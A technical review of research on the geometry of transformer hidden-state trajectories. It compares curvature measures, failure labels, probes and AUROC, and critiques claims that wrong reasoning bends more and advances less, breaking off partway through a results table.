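# Curvature of hidden-state trajectories in transformers and its relation to reasoning failure

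## Hidden states as a trajectory, and what counts as a reasoning failure

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. For every word or word fragment in a text, it keeps a long list of numbers, which it revises many times before producing the next word. Each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point, so successive lists form a path. We can measure the path's length, how far its end lies from its start, and how sharply it bends. Since 2024, a growing number of papers have reported that these measurements differ between correct and incorrect reasoning. The usual finding is that wrong answers come with sharper turns or less net movement, and some researchers propose using this as a warning sign. How far this holds depends a good deal on which path is measured and what counts as a failure.

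### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model begins by cutting its input into tokens: short words, pieces of longer words, digits, punctuation marks. It looks up a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a correction for each token, using that token's current vector and the vectors of the tokens before it, and adds the correction to what was already there. The vector that a token has after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. Writing $h_l$ for the hidden state after layer $l$,

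$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$$

where $f_l$ stands for the computation of the next layer (the notation leaves out the earlier tokens, on which $f_l$ also depends). The added term is the update, and the running sum that the layers build up is the residual stream.

Models differ in their number of layers and the size of their hidden states. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) studied three small models, including GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers and hidden states of 1,536. The formulas for distance and angle work in 768 dimensions just as they do in two.

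After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of the latest token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. For problems in arithmetic or logic, users often have the model write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering.

### Four kinds of trajectory

Ana buys 4 pens at 3 dollars each and 2 notebooks at 5 dollars each, and pays with a 50-dollar note. How much change does she get? A model might write, "Step 1: the pens cost 4 × 3 = 12. Step 2: the notebooks cost 2 × 5 = 10. Step 3: together that makes 22. Step 4: the change is 50 − 22 = 28." Suppose this takes 60 tokens in a model the size of GPT-2 Small. GPT-2 itself would probably get the sum wrong, but its size keeps the numbers manageable. The literature contains four ways to draw a path through this solution.

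One can follow a single token, such as the "22" in Step 4, up through the layers. Pandey and colleagues use a variant in which each point is the average over all the tokens of a short prompt. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) joins the layer paths of all the tokens end to end. For these 60 tokens, that would give 60 × 12 = 720 updates in a row, plus those for the tokens of the question, which the paper also includes.

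A trajectory can instead follow the generated text at a fixed layer, with one point per token. *Beyond Scalars* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this at the final layer. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) does it at five evenly spaced layers and keeps only every tenth state.

A coarser path has one point per reasoning step. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2025) averages the final-layer states of all the tokens in a step. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong et al., 2026) uses the states just before each "Step" marker and just before the final answer. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (Carson and Reisizadeh, 2025) uses the state at the end of each sentence.

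The coarsest path has one point per turn of a conversation. In *Geometry of Divergence*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) record the hidden state at the last token of each user message, at a fixed middle layer. If Ana's problem arrived in three messages (the pens, then the notebooks, then the 50-dollar note and the question), the path would have three points.

A bend needs three points, because the turning angle is the angle between one movement and the next. The four paths therefore offer very different amounts of material:

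| The path runs across | Held fixed | Points in the example | Turning angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | One token | 13, with the starting vector | 11 |
| Generated tokens | One layer | 60 | 58 |
| Reasoning steps | One layer | 4 | 2 |
| Conversation turns | One layer | 3 | 1 |

These four trajectories differ in more than scale. Across layers, the model adds each update to the previous state. Each new token, however, begins from its own starting vector at the bottom of the stack, and earlier tokens influence it through the layers' computations. The researcher calculates the "movement" between tokens afterwards by subtracting one state from the next. The same is true of conversation turns. Liang and colleagues write the state at each turn as the previous state plus a displacement, in the form of the residual equation, but they define the displacement as the difference between the two states,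 so the equation would hold for any two vectors.

The scale of the movement also differs. Carson and Reisizadeh found that jumps between successive sentences were orders of magnitude larger than jumps between successive tokens, and they attribute most of the small token jumps to syntax. The architecture fixes the number of points in a trajectory across layers, while the number in a trajectory across tokens depends on how much the model writes, which tends to grow with the difficulty of the problem.

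*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) measured how hidden states changed over tokens and over layers in the same answers. In a reasoning model, change over tokens separated right answers from wrong ones across a broad range of the higher layers, mostly near the end of the text, while change over layers separated them only at a few specific depths. In a comparison model without reasoning training, neither measure differed much between right and wrong answers.

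A result about one kind of path is at most a reason to look for a similar result about another. Researchers sometimes confuse different kinds of path. For example, Gjølbye and colleagues describe the work of Zhou and colleagues as a study of single tokens across layers, but Zhou and colleagues' method follows averaged final-layer states from step to step.

### Why anyone expected the shape to matter

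Part of the motive is mathematical. To trace the motion of a system whose rate of change is $F(h)$, the simplest numerical recipe, Euler's method, repeats the step

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{old}} + \Delta \cdot F(h_{\text{old}})$$

with a small time interval $\Delta$. Set $\Delta$ to 1 and this has the form of the residual update. Damirchi and colleagues rely on this likeness when they treat depth as time and the hidden state as a moving point, with a velocity, an acceleration and a curvature. The likeness is one of form, though. Euler's method approximates a smooth curve when its steps are small and its rule changes slowly, and a transformer guarantees neither, since each layer has its own learned weights and may add a large update. It justifies computing a curvature. It gives no reason to think that high curvature means bad reasoning.

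For paths across text, the evidence is observational. Carson and Reisizadeh tested how well the hidden state at the end of one sentence predicts the state at the end of the next. A single linear rule explained about 51% of the variance, and a model that switches between four such rules explained about 68% on solutions it had not seen. That is fairly regular for something so complicated. But they fitted the model to describe how states follow one another, not to predict whether the answers were right.

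Neuroscience gave researchers another reason to study curvature. Pandey and colleagues cite findings that the activity of groups of neurons traces paths whose curvature varies with the complexity of a decision. Gjølbye and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models straighten the path of a sentence from layer to layer, much as biological neural systems do. Studying curvature also fits the intuition that someone who is lost doubles back. Jiang and colleagues use roughly this idea when they interpret displacement as progress and curvature as instability.

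### What the studies label as failure

To test any of this, researchers must first sort cases into good and bad, and they do so in at least four ways.

The easiest way to label a reasoning failure is to check whether the final answer is wrong, and Sun and colleagues group their trajectories this way. The check is usually automatic. Depending on which of their three domains a problem comes from, Gjølbye and colleagues run the generated program, compare the mathematical answer symbolically, or search the text for "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable".

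This label depends only on the final answer. Suppose the model had written that the pens cost 4 × 3 = 14 and the notebooks 2 × 5 = 8. The total would still be 22 and the change 28, so the solution would be labeled correct despite two false steps. If the path bent sharply at those steps, a study using final-answer labels would count the bends as evidence against a link between bending and error. The label is equally misleading when the first three steps are sound and the fourth is wrong, because the whole path is then labeled "incorrect".

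A solution labelled "correct" can contain quite different stretches of reasoning. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, took 4,780 solutions with correct answers and had a language model mark the text that came after the answer already had enough support. The marked text need not contain mistakes. The hidden state moved about half as far from one sentence to the next in the marked text as in the rest (21.9 against 44.9 on average).

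A finer label gives the position of the first wrong step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions, each labeled with the position of its first error or marked as having none. The label for the faulty pen solution would point to Step 1. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) uses hidden-state geometry to locate the first error, scoring each step and choosing the first one whose score crosses a threshold. The position of the error matters for any measure of bending, because a path with one point per step has no turning angle at the first step. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers models that use tools such as search engines or databases, found that first errors tend to come late in customer-service tasks, but that many came at the first step in two question-answering collections.

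For agents, meaning models that act over several turns, the label often covers a whole episode. Liang and colleagues use simulated airline and retail service tasks, where an episode counts as failed if its result does not match a reference. An episode can fail for reasons other than poor inference, and successful and failed episodes also differ in what the agent does. In the airline tasks, 29.2% of the three-action sequences in successful episodes included a transfer to a human, compared with 7.5% in failed ones. A difference in the hidden-state path might reflect these actions as much as the quality of the reasoning.

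The last label applies to text that the model did not write. Damirchi and colleagues attach each candidate answer to the question, run the model over the combined text and compare the paths for right and wrong candidates. In Ana's case, they would run the model on the problem once with "28" attached and once with "32". A model that would have answered 28 on its own still produces a path for the wrong candidate, so this design tests how a model processes a false statement. That may well resemble what happens when the model makes its own mistake, but the resemblance needs to be demonstrated.

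Some work on trajectory shape does not label reasoning failures. Zhou and colleagues gave their models ready-made chains of deduction. They state that they cannot relate their measures to the accuracy of answers because they did not study generation.

### Probes and AUROC

Many of these studies use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states. In the simplest case, it multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, such as the probability that the answer will be correct. Researchers fit the weights to labeled examples and test the probe on different ones.

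The usual measure of success is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose three correct answers have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect answers have 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct answer has the higher score in all but one (0.4 and 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Below 0.5, incorrect answers tend to get the higher scores. This happened in the tests by Jiang and colleagues, where a baseline score built from one model's own token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.38 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

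AUROC measures only how well the scores rank the answers. The five answers above have an AUROC of 0.83, but flagging every answer that scores below 0.5 would catch one of the two errors and raise one false alarm.

### Three claims to keep apart

The weakest claim in this literature is that a measure differs on average between right and wrong answers. Sun and colleagues found that the hidden state moved an average of 115.0 units between the last step and the answer marker in correct solutions, and 101.6 in incorrect ones. Between the first two steps, the averages were nearly equal (170.1 and 169.8). Liang and colleagues found that successive updates pointed in more opposed directions in failed episodes. On a scale from −1 to 1, the difference in means ranged from 0.03 to 0.15 across six combinations of task and model. Even when differences like these are real, the two groups can overlap almost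 entirely.

A stronger claim is that the measure predicts errors on new questions. Sun and colleagues report an AUROC of up to 0.87 on new questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after training the probe on other problems from the same set. The shape of the path adds little to this result. Averaged over layers, the probe scored 0.83 with the last movement included and 0.81 from the final hidden state alone.

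*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) points out that a probe tested across questions may detect differences between the questions instead of differences in the reasoning. It therefore compares successful and unsuccessful attempts at the same question. This problem could also affect the results in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026), where a predictor reached AUROCs of 0.88, 0.77 and 0.88 for three model sizes after seeing only the first fifth of each response. The data consisted of 86 questions with three responses each, and for most questions all three responses had the same outcome, so a predictor could do well just by identifying hard questions.

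The strongest claim is that a measure is a *validated failure indicator*, meaning that it flags errors in new cases at a known error rate and adds to what length, difficulty and simpler scores already predict. The probe of Sun and colleagues partly supports such a claim, since it outperformed a count of the steps (AUROC 0.85 against 0.65). When they tested it in other settings without retraining, its AUROC fell to 0.73 on harder mathematics, 0.64 on a broad test of knowledge, and 0.60 on GSM8K itself when the prompt no longer asked for numbered steps.

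The error rate matters because failures may be rare. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, an indicator that flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones would catch 40 errors and raise 190 false alarms.

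## How the bending of a trajectory is measured

Researchers use "curvature" for at least six quantities. Most rise as a path bends more sharply, but one falls. Some depend only on angles, while others also depend on how far the hidden state moves at each step. "Higher curvature" can therefore mean different things in different studies.

All the formulas start from three successive states, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and the two updates between them:

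$$u = x_2 - x_1, \qquad w = x_3 - x_2$$

The algebra is the same whether the states come from successive layers, tokens, reasoning steps or conversation turns. Below, $|u|$ is the length of the vector $u$, and $u \cdot w$ is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates.

### Measures that use only the angle

The turning angle is

$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{u \cdot w}{|u|\,|w|}\right)$$

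The angle between two consecutive updates to the hidden state is 0 degrees when the second continues in the direction of the first, 90 degrees when it is perpendicular to the first, and 180 degrees when it goes in the opposite direction. Pandey and colleagues call this angle the curvature, measure it in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees) and average it over the layers.

The fraction inside the brackets is the update cosine. It is 1 when the path continues straight, 0 for a right-angle turn and −1 for a reversal, so a higher value means less bending. Liang and colleagues call it "temporal curvature" and Damirchi and colleagues call it "directional curvature", so in both papers a high curvature means a straight path. Liang and colleagues interpret the scale correctly, but Damirchi and colleagues write that higher values indicate more abrupt changes of direction, which is the reverse of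 what their formula gives. The only safe way to compare two papers is to check their formulas. Liang and colleagues associate failure with lower curvature and Jiang and colleagues associate it with higher curvature, but in both cases the failing trajectories bend more.

Subtracting the cosine from one gives a number that rises with bending, from 0 for straight on to 2 for a reversal. He and colleagues use this form for the states at sentence boundaries. It has a good geometric justification. The curvature of a smooth curve is the rate at which its direction changes, so shrink both updates to length 1, keeping their directions, and see how far apart the two arrows are. The squared distance between them is

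$$1 + 1 - 2\cos\theta = 2(1 - \cos\theta)$$

This derivation comes from *Hidden Markov Modeling for Maximum Likelihood Neuron Reconstruction* (2021), a paper on tracing the branches of nerve cells, which also involves measuring bends from a few points.

For a single bend, these three measures carry the same information, but their averages over several bends do not always. Two turns of 60 degrees have an average angle of 60 degrees and an average cosine of 0.5. Turns of 0 and 120 degrees have the same average angle, but their average cosine is 0.25.

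### Measures that also depend on distance

Zhou and colleagues use Menger curvature. Draw the circle that passes through the three states, and take one divided by its radius $R$. If $A$ is the area of the triangle that the states form, then

$$\frac{1}{R} = \frac{4A}{|u|\,|w|\,|u+w|} = \frac{2\sin\theta}{|u+w|}$$

where $|u+w|$ is the straight-line distance from the first state to the third. Zhou and colleagues chose this measure because it reflects both angle and distance. Gjølbye and colleagues compute it from the triangle's area and use it to measure how variable the curvature is along a path.

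Jiang and colleagues use what they call extrinsic curvature. They treat the first update as a velocity, $v = u$, and the change from one update to the next as an acceleration, $a = w - u$. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, their formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{\sqrt{|v|^2|a|^2 - (v \cdot a)^2}}{|v|^3}$$

This is simpler than it looks. The top of the fraction is the area of a parallelogram with sides $v$ and $a$. Since $a$ is just $w$ with a copy of $u$ taken away, and sliding one side of a parallelogram along the other leaves its area unchanged, this equals the area of the parallelogram with sides $u$ and $w$, which is $|u|\,|w|\sin\theta$. Dividing by $|u|^3$ gives

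$$\kappa = \frac{|w|\sin\theta}{|u|^2}$$

The third state lies at a distance $|w|\sin\theta$ from the line through the first two. Extrinsic curvature is therefore this distance divided by the squared length of the step from the first state to the second.

The general formula is older. Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference*, applied it to trajectories across layers, but estimated the velocity from both sides of the middle state. For equally spaced layers, this means $v = (u+w)/2$ instead of $v = u$. The area on top stays the same and the bottom changes, so that

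$$\kappa = \frac{8\,|u|\,|w|\sin\theta}{|u+w|^3}$$

Damirchi and colleagues' second measure, "kinematic curvature", is the size of the acceleration divided by the squared speed. If the velocity is the latest update $w$ and the acceleration is $w$ minus the previous update $u$, as elsewhere in their paper, this equals $|w-u|/|w|^2$. On a smooth curve, only the part of the acceleration perpendicular to the velocity contributes to curvature. This formula uses the whole acceleration, so it also includes changes in speed.

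### The same turns under each formula

Suppose the first two states are (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the next step also has length 1. A turn of 60 degrees puts the third state at (1.5, 0.87), a turn of 120 degrees puts it at (0.5, 0.87), and a turn of 180 degrees puts it back at (0, 0). For comparison, the last column shows a path that continues straight but doubles its step length, ending at (3, 0).

| Measure | Used by | 60° turn | 120° turn | 180° turn | Straight, step doubles |
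|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning angle | Pandey and colleagues | 60° | 120° | 180° | 0° |
| Update cosine | Liang and colleagues; Damirchi and colleagues | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| One minus cosine | He and colleagues | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Menger curvature | Zhou and colleagues; Gjølbye and colleagues | 1 | 1.73 | undefined | 0 |
| Extrinsic curvature, velocity from one side | Jiang and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |
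| Extrinsic curvature, velocity from both sides | Manson | 1.33 | 6.93 | undefined | 0 |
| Acceleration over squared speed | Damirchi and colleagues | 1 | 1.73 | 2 | 0.25 |

The last four measures nearly agree when turns are gentle and steps are equal. For a 10-degree turn, they all give 0.17 or 0.18. They differ more when turns are sharp or steps are unequal, and hidden-state trajectories may well have both.

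For steps of fixed length, the version used by Jiang and colleagues peaks at 90 degrees and falls to zero at a complete reversal. It gives the same value for 60 and 120 degrees, because in both cases the third state lies 0.87 to the side. This fits poorly with their interpretation of high curvature as a sign of hesitation, with the model oscillating between exploring and reflecting, because a path that went back and forth between two points would have an extrinsic curvature of zero throughout.

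Menger curvature is undefined at 180 degrees in the table because the third state coincides with the first, and Zhou and colleagues define it only for three distinct points. Just short of a full reversal, it would be close to 2. Menger curvature too can miss an exact reversal. If the path goes forward by 1 and back by 0.5, the three points are distinct but lie on a line, so the curvature is 0.

Unequal steps cause larger problems. For a right-angled corner with a step of 1 followed by a step of 2, the formula of Jiang and colleagues gives 2. If the long step comes first, it gives 0.25, whereas Menger curvature is 0.89 in both directions. Very short steps matter most because the formula divides by the squared length of the current step. A step of 0.1 followed by a right-angled turn and a step of 1 gives 100. The 60-token solution to Ana's problem would have 58 values to average, and if 57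 of them were 1 and one was 100, the average would be 2.7.

Damirchi and colleagues' kinematic curvature is 0.25 for a straight path whose step length doubles from 1 to 2, and 1 for a straight path whose step length halves from 2 to 1. A 60-degree turn with unit steps also has a curvature of 1.

Dividing by the cube of the speed does not make the measure scale-invariant in the ordinary sense, although Jiang and colleagues write that it ensures "scale-invariance". Doubling every state doubles $|w|$ and quadruples $|u|^2$, so the result halves. This is not a flaw, since a circle of twice the radius has half the curvature, and the other distance-based measures in the table halve too. On a smooth curve, dividing by the cubed speed removes the effect of how fast a point travels along the curve, but it does not make large and small paths comparable.

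Jiang and colleagues report that wrong answers combine lower displacement with higher curvature. Shrinking a path to half its size halves its displacement and doubles its extrinsic curvature without changing any angle. Both results could therefore partly reflect the same difference in step length. Reporting the turning angles as well would help show whether the paths also turn more sharply.

Manson's results show the same difficulty. Across prompts, curvature had a strong negative correlation with the distance the state moved between layers (−0.89 in a LLaMA model and −0.56 in a Gemma model). Manson interprets this as a trade-off between moving far and changing direction, but a formula that divides by powers of the step length tends to produce a negative correlation even without such a trade-off. Curvature also had almost no correlation with an angle-based measure of directional change in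 LLaMA (−0.01) and a weak negative one in Gemma (−0.28). If the formula mainly measured turns, we would expect a clear positive correlation.

### What to expect from chance

The update cosine is hard to interpret without a baseline, the value a random path would give. The two natural choices for this baseline differ widely.

If each update points in a random direction, independent of the one before, it is as likely to go somewhat forward as somewhat back, so the average cosine between consecutive updates is 0 and the average angle is 90 degrees. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, individual angles also stay close to 90 degrees. With 768 dimensions and all directions equally likely, the standard deviation of the cosine is about 0.036, so most angles are within 4 degrees of 90. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) uses this baseline for the paths of single words across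 layers and counts the angles that differ from 90 degrees in either direction.

Now suppose that the states themselves are random. Each one is a fixed average $m$ plus an independent deviation, so $x_i = m + e_i$, and the average squared length of a deviation is $\sigma^2$. The average cancels out of the updates:

$$u \cdot w = (e_2 - e_1) \cdot (e_3 - e_2)$$

Multiplied out, this contains products of different deviations, which average zero because the deviations are independent, and the term $-|e_2|^2$, which averages $-\sigma^2$. The squared length of each update averages $2\sigma^2$. In a high-dimensional space, where these quantities stay close to their averages, the cosine is therefore about

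$$\frac{-\sigma^2}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2}\,\sqrt{2\sigma^2}} = -\frac{1}{2}$$

Three random points in a high-dimensional space are roughly equally far apart, so a path through them turns by about 120 degrees, as it would at the corner of an equilateral triangle. The turn is this sharp because the middle state is both the end of the first update and the start of the second. If that state lies far out in some direction, the first update goes out that way and the second comes back.

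So a trajectory can have a strongly negative cosine even when nothing in the reasoning reverses. Real states usually resemble their neighbors, which brings the cosine closer to zero. If the correlation is $\rho$ between neighboring deviations and $\rho^2$ between deviations two states apart, the same calculation gives $-(1-\rho)/2$, which is −0.25 for $\rho = 0.5$ and −0.1 for $\rho = 0.8$.

Steady progress can give a negative value too. Let the state advance by a distance $\delta$ along a straight line at every token, with an independent deviation added each time. The cosine is then about

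$$\frac{\delta^2 - \sigma^2}{\delta^2 + 2\sigma^2}$$

With $\delta = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$, the cosine is −0.33, an angle of 109 degrees, even though the underlying path is straight and advances 59 units over 60 tokens. Keeping only every tenth state makes $\delta = 10$ and raises the cosine to 0.89. Such deviations from the path are plausible, since Carson and Reisizadeh attributed most of the small movements between tokens to syntax. Two studies of the same text can therefore find cosines of opposite sign if one uses every token and the other uses every tenth.

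Liang and colleagues found negative median cosines for most combinations of task and model, and interpret a negative value as a tendency to reverse the previous turn's direction. Successful episodes on coding tasks were an exception, with a median of 0.127. They also built a trigger that switches on extra reasoning when the cosine falls below a threshold, with reported thresholds from −0.10 to −0.25. By the reference values above, an agent whose states merely scattered around a fixed point would fall below all of these thresholds on most turns. Crossing the threshold is therefore no evidence that the agent has turned back on itself, though the trigger may still be useful if it improves results on the tasks.

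He et al. analyzed solutions that all had correct answers. One minus the cosine averaged 1.17 in the retained reasoning and 1.09 in the text after the answer already had enough support. The average cosine was therefore more negative in the retained reasoning (−0.17) than in the later text (−0.09).

Peng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GLOBE*, count reversals explicitly. Their method ends a model's reasoning early if the text seems to be going in circles. It represents each segment of text by a vector from a separate embedding model, not by a hidden state, and scales each vector to length 1. It counts a reversal whenever $u \cdot w$ is negative. Writing $S_{12}$ for the similarity of the first and second segments (the cosine between their vectors), and so on,

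$$u \cdot w = S_{12} + S_{23} - S_{13} - 1$$

If three segments are equally similar but not identical, with pairwise similarity $s$, the dot product of the two updates is $s - 1$, which is negative, and the update cosine is exactly −1/2. Text can count as a reversal even when its topic is drifting. For example, if neighboring segments have a similarity of 0.8 and the first and third have 0.7, the dot product is −0.1. The similarity between the first and third would have to drop below 0.6 to avoid a reversal. Peng and colleagues reduce the risk of false alarms by requiring many reversals together with little net movement before their method stops the model.

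### The space in which the path is drawn

The formulas above treat every number in a hidden state alike. The simplest approach, which Pandey and colleagues use, is to compute distances and angles from the raw states, but a few coordinates with large values can dominate the result. For example, a path through (0, 0), (10, 1) and (0, 2) has a turning angle of 169 degrees because the first coordinate swings out and back while the second advances steadily. Without the first coordinate, the path is straight. Jiang and colleagues argue that raw hidden states do have such outlier dimensions, that these contribute little to the model's predictions, and that curvature measured in the raw space would mostly reflect noise.

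A second option is to normalize the states, dividing each by its length so that all of them lie on a sphere of radius 1. Doubling the raw states then changes none of the measures, which solves the problem of scale. But normalization also changes the shape of the path. The points (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2) lie on a straight line, but after normalization the path through them turns by 32 degrees. A state that only grows longer, from (1, 0) to (2, 0) to (4, 0), does not move at all once normalized, so it has no turning angle. This loses important information only if the model uses the vector's length. Normalization is natural for Peng and colleagues because their embedding model learned to compare texts by angle.

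Manson's approach is to weight distances by their effect on the model's output. A model's next-token probabilities come from scores, one per token in the vocabulary, which it computes by multiplying the last hidden state by its unembedding matrix $W_U$. Manson measures the length of an update $v$ by how much it would change the scores:

$$|v|_G = \sqrt{v^\top G\, v} = |W_U v|, \qquad G = W_U^\top W_U$$

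Angles follow from the same rule, with $u^\top G\, w$ in place of the dot product. If the first coordinate in the example above has so little influence on the scores that the weighting shrinks it by a factor of 100, the turning angle drops from 169 degrees to 11.

Jiang and colleagues adopted this metric for the path across tokens. It can register a change when the probabilities stay the same, although they state that any change it registers reflects a genuine shift in the probabilities. Probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 1 to every score leaves them unchanged. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the metric would count this as a movement of about 224 units (the square root of 50,000). It also gives the same weight to score changes for tokens the model would never choose as to those for leading candidates. For trajectories across layers, an update can barely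 affect the scores directly but still matter a great deal because later layers use it.

The size of the entries in the unembedding matrix sets the scale of all the distances, which makes curvature hard to compare between models. Manson found a mean curvature of about 0.00004 in Gemma3-1b and 0.074 in LLaMA3.2-3b, a ratio of about 2,000, and concluded that Gemma's trajectories bend only mildly. But rewording a prompt changed the step lengths roughly 400 to 600 times as much in Gemma as in LLaMA, which suggests that Gemma's steps were much longer to begin with. Longer steps lower this kind of curvature even if the angles are identical, so the ratio may be a poor measure of how sharply either model's trajectories turn.

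After weighting, Jiang and colleagues reduce the path to eight dimensions. They measure how the updates vary in correct and incorrect solutions, scale the two sets of measurements to the same overall size, subtract the incorrect set from the correct one, and keep the eight directions with the largest remainder. They compute all curvatures and displacements in this smaller space, which the correctness labels have already helped to choose. The procedure also favors directions in which correct solutions move relatively more. Since longer steps lower extrinsic curvature, part of the gap in curvature could come from the choice of directions. That choice probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because their detector kept most of its performance without the projection. For one model, the area under the precision-recall curve (another measure of how well scores separate right from wrong) fell from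 0.661 to 0.624 on GPQA and from 0.828 to 0.813 on GSM8K.

Pictures of trajectories in two or three dimensions deserve more suspicion. Damirchi and colleagues plot smooth paths for correct answers and jagged ones for incorrect answers, but acknowledge that the projection, which uses the labels, exaggerates the separation. Manson first measured curvature after compressing the states with UMAP, a common method for plotting high-dimensional data, and then compared the angles with those in the full space. The median correlation between the two was 0.47 for Gemma and −0.25 for LLaMA, and Manson abandoned the compressed version.

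## The view that wrong reasoning turns more and advances less

A person who is lost in a problem tries one approach, drops it and tries another, instead of moving from one step to the next as someone who knows how to solve it usually does. If a language model's hidden states behave similarly, they should advance less and change direction more in a wrong solution than in a right one. *Tracing the Traces* (Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues, 2025) had already found that the total movement of the hidden states during a solution, and how far the intermediate updates lead toward the final state, help to predict whether the solution succeeds.

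The fullest case for this view comes from two 2026 studies. Jiang and colleagues use TRACED, a method published at ICML, to follow hidden states from token to token. Liang and colleagues follow agents from one conversation turn to the next. Both report that trajectories bend more and spread out less when reasoning fails, in every combination of model and task they compare.

### Why a lost model might wander

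Jiang and colleagues offer a simple theory. At every token the hidden state moves by a drift $v$, which stands for the logical direction of the argument, plus a random push. Two successive updates are then $u = v + e_1$ and $w = v + e_2$. They work out what happens when either the drift or the noise dominates, and the same reasoning covers everything in between. If the pushes are independent and their squared length averages $s^2$, the update cosine in a high-dimensional space is about

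$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{|v|^2}{|v|^2 + s^2}$$

With almost no noise, the cosine between consecutive steps is close to 1 and the path is nearly straight. When the random pushes are as long as the drift, the cosine is 0.5 (a turn of 60 degrees), and when they are three times as long, it is 0.1 (84 degrees). Drift also carries the state further. Sixty steps of unit length end 60 units from the start if they all point the same way, but only about 8 units away if their directions are random. A loss of direction would therefore produce both sharper turns and less progress.

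The theory's weak point is its assumption that drift dominates in correct reasoning and vanishes in incorrect reasoning. Jiang and colleagues derive the geometry from this assumption, so the theory describes what wrong reasoning would look like if it lacked direction. Only data can show whether it does. Suppose a model writes that Ana's four pens cost 14 dollars and then continues directly to a wrong total. Its trajectory has plenty of drift. Jiang and colleagues concede that displacement might miss a model that moves confidently in a wrong direction, and they suggest that curvature can detect such cases. But under their theory a confident path is straight, so curvature should miss them too.

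The derivation also uses a different measure from the experiments. It uses one minus the cosine, which depends only on the angle, while the experiments use extrinsic curvature, which also depends on step length. Right-angled turns with steps of length 10 have an extrinsic curvature of 0.1, while 30-degree turns with steps of length 1 have 0.5. A path of pure noise with long enough steps could therefore have a lower measured curvature than a fairly direct path.

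### From a written solution to two numbers

The experiments cover four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, were trained to write long reasoning before answering. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, are ordinary chat models. Besides GSM8K and GPQA, the benchmarks are MATH (competition mathematics), TheoremQA (problems that require a theorem from mathematics or science), Social IQA (questions about people's motives and reactions) and Understanding Fables (picking the moral of a story).

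Jiang and colleagues sampled ten solutions to each question from the model, with enough randomness that the solutions differed. A program checked the final answers, and a larger language model judged the unclear cases. People manually checked 100 of the larger model's verdicts and agreed with more than 95% of them. The researchers used 80% of the data for fitting and 20% for testing, and kept all ten solutions to a question in the same set.

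The test excluded solutions that hit the length limit before finishing. In some of these, the model presumably kept repeating itself until it reached the limit, and such cases should fit the view best. Excluding them probably makes it harder for the test to support the view.

The method takes the final-layer hidden state $h_t$ of each token $t$ and converts it to a point with eight coordinates:

$$z_t = B^\top G^{1/2} h_t$$

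Here $G$ is the weighting by the unembedding matrix, and $B$ holds eight directions that the researchers choose using the correctness labels. These directions are the eigenvectors of $C^+ - \lambda C^-$ with the largest eigenvalues, where $C^+$ and $C^-$ describe how the updates vary in correct and incorrect solutions, and $\lambda$ scales $C^-$ to the same overall size as $C^+$. For DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, this reduces 4,096 numbers per token to eight. When the researchers varied the number of directions from 2 to 10, performance rose and then leveled off at about 8.

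From the path through these points they compute two features. For a solution of $T$ tokens, the measure of progress is

$$M = \frac{|z_T - z_0|}{T}$$

and the measure of instability, $K$, is the average extrinsic curvature over the path. If Ana's 60-token solution ends 30 units from where it began, $M$ is 0.5. A 300-token solution with the same start and end would have an $M$ of 0.1, so the measure penalizes long answers by construction. It is also not the same as directness, which divides the net displacement by the length of the path. A low $M$ can mean that the path doubles back, but small steps would lower it too.

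The last stage is a classifier whose only inputs are $M$ and $K$. It fits one two-dimensional bell curve to the correct solutions and another to the incorrect ones, each with an average and a spread for both inputs. A new solution counts as correct if it is more probable under the first curve than under the second. Suppose $M$ averages 0.5 in correct solutions and 0.3 in incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both. A solution with an $M$ of 0.45 lies 0.5 standard deviations from the correct average and 1.5 from the incorrect one, which favors "correct" by odds of about 2.7 to 1. A somewhat high $K$ lowers these odds. The classifier has only ten numbers to fit, five for each curve, so it carries little risk of overfitting, far less than the choice of the eight directions.

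### How well the two numbers separate right from wrong

Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, AUROC ranges from 0.62 to 0.87. The scores are highest on average for DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. Jiang and colleagues also tested each feature separately, with these results for that model:

| Benchmark | Curvature alone | Displacement alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
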